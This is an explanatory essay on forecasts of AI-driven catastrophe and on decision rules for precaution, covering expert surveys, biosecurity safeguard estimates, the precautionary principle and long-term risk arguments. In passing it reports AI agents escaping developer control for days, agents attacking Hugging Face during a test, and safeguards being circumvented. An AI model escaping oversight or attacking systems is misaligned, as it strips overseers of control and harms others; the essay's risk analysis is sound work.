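Kauk put the general question to 241 language models, and their median answer was also 10%. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers'. As Kauk recognises, this agreement adds almost no evidence, because the models have probably learned from what people wrote about AI risk, including the published surveys.

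### Warnings from individuals

In September 2026 several well-known researchers gave their own estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a figure of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who gave no time limit. It also reports second-hand that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Unlike most such figures, Williams's is explicitly conditional on a lack of precautions.

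Someone who works inside an AI company may know things that outsiders don't, so their testimony that a particular system escaped its controls deserves close attention. Their personal probability of extinction is harder to use, because inside knowledge does not show how governments and other companies will respond. Journalists also have more reason to report a frightening estimate than a reassuring one, so an average of the estimates in the news would be badly biased. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also knows the technology well and thinks fears of an unstoppable takeover are overblown.

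### Superforecasters and domain experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions, ran a tournament in which superforecasters and domain experts estimated the chance of various catastrophes and tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and months of argument did little to close the gap.

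Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters also gave lower figures than experts for most biological risks. The gap was much larger for extreme outcomes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts the forecasts for genetically engineered pandemics into annual rates. For the present risk that a given individual dies, the rate based on experts' answers is about four times the superforecasters' (0.0075% against 0.002%). For the later risk of human extinction, it is more than a hundred times the superforecasters' (0.0228% against 0.0002%).

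It is unclear which group's forecasts to trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and that skill may not help much with forecasting events in 2100. Domain experts know more about the danger, but many chose the field because they were already worried about it.

The institute followed up with *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), which brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. After weeks of discussion, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. Their forecasts implied that learning what happens by 2030 would resolve only a small part of the disagreement. The groups were much closer on the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which they put at roughly 40% and 30%. Much of the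 dispute was therefore about how quickly AI would change the world and how much evidence such an unusual claim requires.

The institute's newer panel lets readers separate some of the disagreement about speed from the disagreement about danger. Between May and June 2026 it asked experts for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians:

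| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts expected rapid progress to be more dangerous because people would have less time to adapt. But the table does not compare a world with precautions to one without. The experts assumed some reaction in their estimates, as Carlsmith did in his 5%. Some panellists expected early disasters to prompt protective laws, and the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict an AI release on safety grounds by 2030.

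In an earlier survey of the panel, the average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario, as *Introducing LEAP* now makes clear. An expert could give this answer if they were certain that about a quarter of the panel would say so, or if they saw a 23% chance that everybody would. The two rows therefore can't be weighted by treating 23% as the probability of rapid progress.

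AI benchmark results have also outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations, as the institute's staff acknowledge. This is a reason to pay more attention to the rapid row. It is weaker evidence that its figures are too low, because predicting what AI can do is different from predicting how much harm people will let it cause.

### Biological risk with and without safeguards

Forecasts are most useful for judging a precaution when they specify it. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the experts' median estimates.

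With no assumption about AI, the median was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. The institute then asked the experts to suppose that two kinds of safeguard were also in place. Developers would have to keep the weights of frontier models (the numbers that let anyone who has them run the model) private and protect the models against jailbreaks. Major economies would also require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. With both safeguards, the median fell to 0.4%.

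So AI added 0.95 percentage points to the baseline, and the safeguards took away 0.85 of them:

(1.25 − 0.4) / (1.25 − 0.3) ≈ 89%.

The experts thought the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. In the cost-benefit test, p₀ − p₁ is therefore 0.85 percentage points a year in a world with such an AI. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, this means 850 fewer expected deaths a year, and more if the epidemic is larger.

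This calculation subtracts medians, so the typical expert may not have expected exactly this reduction. It also treats the safeguards' whole effect as a reduction in AI's contribution, but screening DNA orders would also stop some attackers who never use AI, so it should lower the 0.3% baseline too. If screening cut the baseline to 0.2%, AI would still add 0.2 points with the safeguards in place, and the safeguards would have removed 79% of AI's contribution instead of 89%. To calculate this properly, the institute would have to ask experts about a world with screening but without the more capable AI.

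The forecast also depends on whether people adopt the safeguards and how well those safeguards work. AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, and a law that keeps future model weights private cannot recall weights that developers have already released. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models a narrower danger, an epidemic started by a lone attacker, and finds a similar pattern. The annual risk rises from 0.15% to 1.0% with AI help and is lower with mitigations. But the Forecasting Research Institute helped the paper's author run a survey, so the two results are not fully independent.

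### How well the biology forecasts have held up

The experts in the 2025 study also gave a median of 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

Taken literally, their answers implied that the risk was now about five times the baseline. Yet *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that a later group of 77 forecasters still gave a median of 0.3% for 2028. The questions were mostly different and went to a different group, and the later definition of an outbreak was slightly broader. Still, it seems likely that either the earlier experts overrated the importance of the test or the later forecasters paid too little attention to its result. Conditional forecasts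 can be a poor guide to what people will believe once the condition is met.

Parry and colleagues had asked the 77 forecasters to predict the results of the randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with AI or with only the internet. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Superforecasters came closest, with a median of 16% for the AI group, while virologists expected 40%. The samples were small, so this is only weak evidence that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of viruses.

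Forecasters therefore underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. A bias towards alarm or complacency would not explain both errors. Forecasters seem instead to have had trouble connecting test scores to practical results, which is also the difficulty with most forecasts of catastrophe.

Learning the trial's results changed the risk estimates only a little. Of the 65 forecasters who took a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It would rise to 0.7% if a new trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. These answers are reasonable, since a trial with novices is relevant to only some of the ways an outbreak could begin. The middle half of the original estimates spanned a two-hundredfold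 range, from 0.005% to 1%.

### A wider comparison with less precise precautions

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Each expert estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments only continued their existing practices, and again if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

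| Risk | Existing practices | With pragmatic efforts | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |

The first column is closer to p₀ than anything in the AI Impacts surveys. The experts clearly thought precaution would help, but that a good deal of risk would remain. All 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with the pragmatic efforts.

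However, the threshold for catastrophe is quite low. More than a million deaths would count, but so would intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation or more than $100 billion in losses, which is less than the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The figures are not comparable with the Forecasting Research Institute's estimates for the death of a tenth of humanity. Even allowing for the low threshold, they look high. The institute's panel put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2031 at no more than about one in four. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave nearly as high a chance to catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher.

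Saeri and colleagues deliberately did not specify the pragmatic efforts, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. One expert might have been thinking of better testing and another of strict international limits. The average severity rating also fell by a similar amount for each of the 24 risks, between 0.36 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale. The experts may have been expressing mainly a general belief that precaution helps, rather than a judgement about particular measures. The biology study covers only one danger, but it is more useful for choosing a policy because it describes safeguards that a government could adopt.

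### Whether risk probabilities should guide policy

In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that probabilities of existential catastrophe from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no set of past cases similar enough to provide a base rate, like the driver records insurers use to estimate the chance of a car crash. They also have no well-tested theory that predicts what advanced AI will do, like the theory of motion astronomers use to estimate the chance of some asteroid strikes. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, and nobody can check whether they are good at judging events that have never happened.

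Forecasts are hard to score even for events much less extreme than extinction. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. Fifty years without an epidemic would have a probability of 86% if the first is right and 47% if the second is. That outcome would therefore only slightly favour the first forecaster, although their estimates differ by a factor of five.

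Defenders of forecasting reply that policy needs some estimate. A government that refuses to spend $1 billion on preventing a $1 trillion loss is acting as if the spending would reduce the probability of the loss by less than 0.1 percentage points. Narayanan and Kapoor instead prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, such as making society more resilient. This avoids relying on one number, but someone still has to judge how much each policy would help and whether that is enough.

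Their criticism is convincing for a figure such as 10% by 2100, which combines guesses about technology, politics and human responses over several generations. It applies less strongly to a short-term forecast with specified conditions. For the biology study, researchers can test whether AI helps novices make viruses and whether screening catches dangerous orders. The randomised trial did correct people's beliefs about one of these questions. Such tests will not settle the study's 1.25% probability, which researchers cannot observe, but they can show which assumptions behind it are wrong.

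Past technological alarms might provide a crude base rate. People have predicted disaster from many inventions, and none has caused human extinction. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has not yet happened, 20 alarms without an extinction give a probability of about 4.5% for the next one. With 200 alarms, the probability falls to about 0.5%, so the answer depends mostly on what counts as an alarm. A record without extinctions is also less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be alive to record an extinction, an effect known as the anthropic shadow.

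The choice of comparison matters just as much. Someone who compares AI to other consumer technologies will expect accidents, regulation and gradual improvement, while someone who compares it to the arrival of a more capable species will notice that humans have driven many other animals to extinction. Both comparisons have some merit, and there is no statistical rule for combining them. The history of technology supports Narayanan and Kapoor on this point.

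We can learn more from that history about precaution than about extinction. Some alarms had little basis, but others look false today because people acted on them. Engineers repaired a great deal of software before the year 2000, and governments restricted the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Counting those warnings as failed predictions would make precaution look less useful every time it worked. By contrast, doctors had linked asbestos to fatal lung disease by the 1930s, but many countries kept using it for decades, and very large numbers of people died.

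## When uncertain evidence justifies precaution

A precaution can be worthwhile even if the catastrophe it guards against will probably never happen. The earlier cost-benefit test is an expected-value test, and another way to write it is

p × e × L > c.

Here p is the probability of catastrophe without the precaution and e is the fraction of that risk the precaution removes, so p × e equals p₀ − p₁. L and c are the loss and the cost, as before. This form separates disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is from disagreement about how well the precaution works.

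Suppose an international security programme would cost $2 trillion and remove a tenth of the risk, p, that AI causes human extinction this century. Let the loss, L, be $1,000 trillion, counting only the eight billion people alive today at a modest $125,000 each. If p is 5%, the programme avoids an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.1 × $1,000 trillion, or $5 trillion, and passes the test. It fails if p is below 2%.

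Informed people disagree about p by much more than that. In the 2024 study that paired people worried about AI with sceptics, the median estimate was about 20% among the worried and about 0.12% among the sceptics. The table applies both estimates to the programme and two other measures, using invented costs and effects for all three.

| Measure | Cost | Risk removed | Loss avoided if p = 0.12% | Loss avoided if p = 20% | Worthwhile if p exceeds |
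|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | $5 billion | 1% | $12 billion | $2 trillion | 0.05% |
| International security programme | $2 trillion | 10% | $120 billion | $20 trillion | 2% |
| Long worldwide halt | $150 trillion | 50% | $600 billion | $100 trillion | 30% |

On these figures, both groups should support testing and oppose the halt, and their disagreement about p affects only whether they should support the security programme. Valuing each life ten times as highly would lower every threshold by a factor of ten, and the worried group should then support the halt too.

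A government that cannot tell which group is right can average their probabilities, and the high estimate will dominate the average. Even if it thinks the sceptics are nine times as likely to be right, its p is 0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%, so the security programme still narrowly passes.

Averaging p and e separately is riskier, because precautions may work worst when the danger is greatest. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, p is 20% and a precaution removes 5% of the risk. If it is easy, p is 1% and the precaution removes half of it. Multiplying the average p by the average e gives a reduction of 2.9 percentage points, but the true average reduction is 0.75 points.

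### Weak and strong forms of the precautionary principle

Many people reject this test for AI because nobody knows p well enough to use it. The precautionary principle is meant for such cases. Its best-known statement is in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This form of the principle is weak because it removes only one excuse for doing nothing, and governments can still reject a measure as not cost-effective.

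A group of scientists, officials and activists went further in the Wingspread Statement of 1998. They called for precautions against threats to health or the environment, and held that whoever proposes a risky activity should bear the burden of proof. Applied to AI, the weak form means a government cannot refuse to test models merely because nobody has proved them dangerous. Under the strong form, a developer would have to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

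Makers of new medicines already work under a rule like this. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American think tank AEI, traces the European Union's AI Act to the same approach. It argues that this approach suits generative models badly and that rules for specific applications would be better. Such rules might work well for a medical chatbot, but they would have done little about the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test inside an AI developer.

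The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the best-known objection to the strong form of the precautionary principle. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that the strong form forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between, because every option carries some risk. For example, a government cannot prove that blocking a new AI model won't delay a life-saving medicine, so the strong form rules out blocking the model as well as releasing it. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, doubts for similar reasons that the principle can settle whether to keep developing AI.

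Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people look at some risks and overlook others. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they pay most attention to dangers that come easily to mind. The 2023 survey of AI researchers fits this explanation, since respondents gave catastrophe a higher probability when the question named a cause.

His objection works against a principle that covers every risk, however small. But most advocates limit theirs to serious threats, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. Critics reply that the weaker versions are trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty, but governments have often delayed action because proof was missing, including when the harm turned out to be real.

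### Steel's test of consistency

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel tries to keep the principle demanding without making it contradict itself. He proposes that a precaution should be proportional to the threat's plausibility and severity, and he divides proportionality into two requirements. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also count against it. Efficiency requires choosing the cheapest precaution that is consistent in this sense. Steel also rules out decision methods that uncertainty can paralyse, such as a cost-benefit analysis that requires exact probabilities.

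One version of the precautionary principle would restrict any activity if there is scientific evidence that it could cause a catastrophe. This might not justify a pause by only the most careful developers if there is also evidence that careless rivals would take the lead and cause a catastrophe themselves. Even testing has to be checked for consistency with the principle, because tests can cause harm too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test. A well-isolated test is much easier to justify than one connected to the internet.

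However, consistency does not account for the size of the two risks. Suppose a worldwide halt would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by ten percentage points but add 0.1 points to the chance of a catastrophic pandemic that AI could have prevented. If both dangers meet the standard of evidence, the halt fails Steel's check even though it makes people much safer. Steel allows users to adjust that standard, so they could raise it until only the AI danger qualifies. But to choose the standard sensibly, they would have to compare the two risks, which the expected-value test already does openly.

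### Gardiner's conditions for guarding against the worst case

Another way to repair the principle is to use the maximin rule, which is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. This is often a poor way to decide. Suppose a cautious option yields 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, while a bold option yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the cautious option because 6 is more than 5, even if there is a 99% chance that things go well and the bold option is worth more than twice as much on average. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, but attractive under certain conditions.

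The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed four such conditions in 2006, drawing on John Rawls. He would use maximin only if nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. His everyday example is buying insurance.

AI partly meets the condition about probabilities. Estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100 are very uncertain, and Sunstein's later essay *‘We simply do not know’* mentions AI as a danger that some people think cannot be assigned a probability. But people are not completely ignorant. A government confident only that p lies between 0.12% and 20% can still decide about any measure whose threshold falls outside that range.

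A catastrophe meets the requirement that threats be realistic more easily than extinction does. AI agents have already escaped their developers' control for several days, and safeguards against misuse are still vulnerable to attack. The later stages of a path to extinction are much more speculative, although there are some theoretical reasons to take them seriously.

Extinction is certainly unacceptable, but maximin also requires an option that avoids it. In Steel's summary of Gardiner's view, the precaution must ensure that the catastrophe does not happen. No known safeguard does this for AI. If a precaution cuts the chance of extinction from 10% to 1%, extinction is still the worst case, so maximin gives no reason to take the precaution, which is a serious defect in a rule for reducing risk.

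AI is furthest from meeting the condition that people care little about what they give up by taking precautions. A few weeks of testing may sacrifice very little, but a long halt could slow growth and delay cures, and people who die before a cure arrives cannot be compensated. Whether the condition is met also depends on who is choosing. Someone healthy and comfortable may care little about faster progress, while someone with a fatal illness may care about almost nothing else. Insisting that no benefit can outweigh any chance of extinction would rule out far too much, including many ordinary activities with a tiny chance of leading to disaster.

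Gardiner's rule therefore best supports precautions that sacrifice little, which would usually pass the expected-value test anyway. Steel similarly objects that the rule's conditions describe easy decisions on which many rules agree, so they offer little help once a precaution requires a large sacrifice.

Precautionary rules can also contradict one another in harder cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example by Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying and a chemical might save it but would harm animals that drink there. If the treatment fails, the loss is 17, compared with 12 if the lake dies untreated, so maximin favours leaving it alone. But leaving the lake alone when the treatment would have worked adds 7 to the loss, while treating it needlessly adds only 5. Minimising the largest possible regret therefore favours treating the lake.

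### Giving worse outcomes more weight

In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), the philosopher Lara Buchak proposes a less extreme rule, in which a cautious person gives worse outcomes extra weight but still counts the better ones. For instance, they might square the probability of the good outcome and give the rest of the weight to the bad one. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, the weight on the good outcome falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and the weight on catastrophe rises from 0.1 to 0.19.

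For small risks, this is roughly the same as doubling the probability of catastrophe. The security programme would then be worthwhile at a probability of about 1% instead of 2%. That difference matters, but it is much smaller than the more than 150-fold gap between the worried group's estimates and the sceptics'.

Buchak also argues that someone who chooses for others without knowing their attitudes to risk should assume that they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. This argument has some force for the heads of AI companies, who are choosing for billions of people. It applies less neatly to AI than to climate change. In Buchak's climate model, people today bear the burden of precautions that protect later generations, whereas slower AI progress would harm many of the same people whom an AI catastrophe would kill.

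Unclear probabilities give a different reason to focus on bad outcomes. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, distinguishes caution about risk from ambiguity aversion, which means acting as if the unfavourable probabilities were correct. An ambiguity-averse government facing a range of 0.12% to 20% would act as if p were close to 20%. This makes a much bigger difference than doubling p, but it gives great influence to whoever supplies the highest credible estimate. If a forecaster who estimates 70% also counts as credible, the worldwide halt passes as well.

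### Waiting for evidence that may come too late

Irreversibility is a stronger reason for caution than pessimism is. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of being unsafe, and releasing it gains 10 units if it is safe and loses 100 if it is not. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so the release looks worthwhile.

Now suppose the developer can wait a year and run a test that shows for certain whether the system is safe, but the delay reduces the gain from 10 to 9. The developer releases the system only if it passes, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 9, or 8.55. The extra 4.05 is the net value of waiting for information.

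A perfect test is unrealistic, but waiting is still better if the test catches more than 19% of unsafe systems and never rejects a safe one. If people learn nothing during the year, the value of waiting falls to 3.55 and they should release the system immediately. Advocates of delay therefore need to explain what people would learn and how they would use it.

The result also depends on whether people can undo the release. If they could withdraw an unsafe system after losing only 5 units, releasing it now would be worth 9.25, which is better than waiting even for a perfect test. This is a reason to be more careful with a model whose weights anyone can download than with one that stays on the developer's computers. Precautions can also be hard to reverse. A licensing system might entrench a few companies, or a surveillance system might remain long after the danger has passed.

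The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI capabilities advance quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to interpret. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Studies can fall far behind the newest models. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, then by the end of a year-long study, new models can handle tasks eight times as long as the models it tested could. The randomised biology trial had this problem, because companies had already begun to replace the models it tested.

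Governments can ease the dilemma by starting with measures that are easy to undo and that also produce evidence. For example, if companies had to report incidents along with the total number of runs, outsiders could estimate how often agents escape. Governments and companies can also agree in advance how to respond to a given test result. They would still have to judge which results matter, but they would lose less time arguing between finding a danger and acting on it.

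### Tiny probabilities and the ignition of the atmosphere

Expected-value reasoning seems to go wrong when the probability is tiny and the possible loss is vast. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If future generations are included, even a probability of 10⁻³⁰ gives trillions of expected deaths under some of Bostrom's estimates of how many people could ever live.

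Häggström, a mathematician, thinks that crossing a street has a higher chance than 10⁻³⁰ of setting off a global catastrophe, so anyone who took these calculations literally could hardly justify crossing one. The problem resembles Pascal's wager, in which the prospect of an infinite reward outweighs every ordinary consideration. Häggström gives serious weight to the 8,000 expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk, but doesn't think they are enough on their own to forbid taking it.

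This worry has little force at the probabilities that most forecasters give for AI catastrophe. Even the sceptics' 0.12% is about one in 800, and people often insure against less likely events. The worry is serious at probabilities near 10⁻³⁰ and disputed at one in a million. But the relevant probability is p × e, so the worry can still apply if a measure has almost no effect. If p is 5%, an action that removes a billionth of the risk has only a one-in-20-billion chance of preventing the catastrophe. The argument for that action depends on a tiny probability, even though the catastrophe itself is not improbable.

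The physicists who built the first atomic bombs faced a real case of this kind in the 1940s. They feared that a nuclear explosion might start a runaway reaction in the air and end life on Earth. Most thought this very unlikely. Three of them studied the problem more closely and reached the same conclusion, but their report called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations". The first test went ahead in July 1945, and scientists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited. Häggström presents the test as a gamble taken despite the doubts in the report. But the report is dated 1946, so it is only indirect evidence of what the physicists believed before the test.

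Suppose their calculation had given a probability of 10⁻³⁰. As with the particle accelerators that Sandberg and his colleagues studied, the chance of a mistake would have mattered more than the calculated probability. If the calculation had one chance in a thousand of containing a serious error, and one chance in a thousand of ignition if it did, the overall probability was about one in a million. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that is about 2,300 expected deaths. The best precaution was therefore to check the work. A check that caught nine out of ten such errors would have avoided about 2,070 of those expected deaths.

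It is less clear whether the check justified delaying the test. The war was killing thousands of people a day, so if postponing the test by a month had prolonged the war by a month, the delay could have caused more deaths than the check prevented. But a separate team could have repeated the calculation while others prepared the bomb. That precaution would have required very few resources and been worthwhile even without counting future generations.

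Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources, and asked for further research. In both cases people went ahead because they thought it was probably safe. But OpenAI could have withdrawn GPT-4 if something had gone wrong, while nobody could have put out a burning atmosphere. On the other hand, nuclear physicists could calculate whether a reaction would sustain itself, whereas AI researchers have no comparably reliable way to predict what a more capable model will do.

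### One release or all of them

The ignition test was a single decision, but companies keep releasing new models. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2% chance that continued AI development causes extinction, because advanced AI might also save humanity from other dangers. He calls the highest risk a person would accept their Faust parameter. Häggström discusses this idea without giving his own parameter, but he thinks the current risk is far above it.

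He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases. To keep the total risk at 2%, each release's risk would have to be below 0.06%. The risks may not be independent, since one unsolved problem could affect every model, but we can still infer little about the total risk from a limit on each release.

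Vredenburgh argues that the precautionary principle has this problem too. Suppose a government forbids any activity with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe, and each new model adds 0.05%. Every release is acceptable on its own, but 40 releases carry a total risk of about 2%. The principle will probably favour release if the government considers one model at a time, because the added risk is tiny and the benefits are large, but it will probably favour caution if the government considers the whole series. The principle doesn't specify which way to look at the decision. Vredenburgh expects politicians to take the short-term view, as they have with climate change.

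The expected-value test works better because it has no threshold below which a risk stops counting. With L at $1,000 trillion, a 0.05% risk is an expected loss of $500 billion, so the benefits of that one release would have to exceed $500 billion. But the test can also go wrong if it leaves out indirect effects, such as rivals rushing to release more dangerous models in response.

Vredenburgh also asks whether an accident could lead governments to act when the principle does not. This is more plausible for what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, where a serious but limited accident might lead to a ban. It is less plausible for accumulative risk, because a weakening system can absorb shocks until it is close to collapse. Vredenburgh compares such a system to banks that gradually reduced their cash reserves. As long as a bank in trouble could borrow from others, its difficulties did not lead to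 stricter rules. Central banks now run stress tests to find such weaknesses before a crisis, and she suggests developing similar methods for social systems that depend on AI.

Relying on accidents also raises a moral problem. A regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident would use its victims as a mere means to protect everyone else. A regulator who did not intend an accident would have to hope for one bad enough to prompt a ban but not to end humanity. Vredenburgh concludes that survival would then depend largely on luck. Her argument is strongest against plans that rely on an eventual ban. Stress tests and incident reporting cost much less than a ban, so governments can justify them at a much lower probability of catastrophe and without waiting for an accident.

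## Macrostrategic arguments about the direction of AI development

The decision rules discussed so far mostly assess one precaution at a time by its effects on people alive today. Macrostrategists also consider everyone who might live later, and ask which choices about AI would matter most over that much longer period.

### Safety before speed

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins with a fact that seems to favour the fastest possible progress. An advanced civilisation could support enormous numbers of people around other stars, whose energy now goes to waste. On his most conservative estimate, each second of delay costs more than ten trillion potential lives. Yet he concludes that safety matters far more than speed:

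1. A future life is worth as much as a present one, and more good lives are better than fewer.
2. Civilisation could last for billions of years.
3. People can change the date at which it spreads to the stars by a few decades at most, but they can also change the chance that it ever does.
4. Therefore, reducing existential risk matters far more than speeding up progress.

Suppose the good future lasts a billion years and every year of it is equally valuable. Delaying that future by a year loses a billionth of its value, while cutting existential risk by one percentage point gains a hundredth. The cut is therefore worth ten million years of delay.

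*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) proposes maxipok, the rule of thumb that we should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. For AI, this means accepting a slower pace whenever that makes survival even slightly more likely. It doesn't mean stopping for ever, because Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket that burns just enough fuel to hover will crash when the fuel runs out, so it does better to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity.

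Critics can most easily dispute the first premise. Many people think we have duties to those who exist but no duty to bring more people into existence. Bostrom accepts that on this view the conclusion changes, because extinction is bad mainly for cutting about 40 years from each existing life, a harm comparable to poverty and disease. If advanced technology might greatly extend life, people alive now also have a reason to hurry, since they will die of old age if it comes too late. A 70-year-old and a newborn could then reasonably want AI to develop at different speeds.

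### How persistent risk shrinks the future

The philosopher David Thorstad, who also doubts that AI will improve itself explosively, grants Bostrom's moral premises in *High risk, low reward* and asks how much future there is to save. Suppose every century of human life has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r)/r.

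At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

A precaution that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r, and survivors can expect a total value of v/r, counting this century. The product is f × v, which doesn't depend on r, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether that risk starts at 20% or at 2%. Saving humanity from one danger does little for the distant future if a similar danger will probably kill everyone soon afterwards.

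What Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis holds that risk is high now but will soon become very low. If it is true, precaution can have astronomical value. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of removing a tenth of this century's risk, assuming a 20% risk per century until the perilous period ends.

| Risk per century afterwards | Peril lasts 2 centuries | Peril lasts 10 centuries | Peril lasts 50 centuries |
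|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Bostrom gives several reasons to expect such a fall in risk. Space colonies would protect humanity from any disaster confined to one planet, and an advanced civilisation would have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover and better advice about them. Others hope that humanity will become wiser or more united. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how wisdom would reduce the risk by that much. He also argues that uniting countries that each hold at least 5% of the world's population would make safety at most twenty times as important to the resulting government, much less than the hypothesis requires.

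He deliberately leaves aside the possibility that AI itself will end the perilous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single body that could manage every other danger. This possibility matters most here. People can still claim astronomical value for making AI safe if they expect it to be that powerful, but not if they expect it to resemble electricity, because such a technology would not make the world permanently safe.

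Thorstad's result leaves the ordinary case for precaution intact. A tenth of a century of life for eight billion people is 80 billion years of life, which would justify a very expensive programme but not ignoring every other problem.

### Considerations that reverse the advice

The crucial considerations Bostrom looked for can reverse a strategy more than once. Suppose a government subsidises faster AI progress to cure diseases. It then learns that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field, could cause an existential catastrophe. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guesses that the risk would be 50% if someone built superintelligence immediately, and that each year of safety research would lower it by one percentage point. The government should now slow AI down.

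The government then learns that a safe superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. If those dangers carry a 3% risk of existential catastrophe each year, waiting a year lowers humanity's chance of survival from 50% to about 49.5% (0.97 × 51%), so the government should speed up again.

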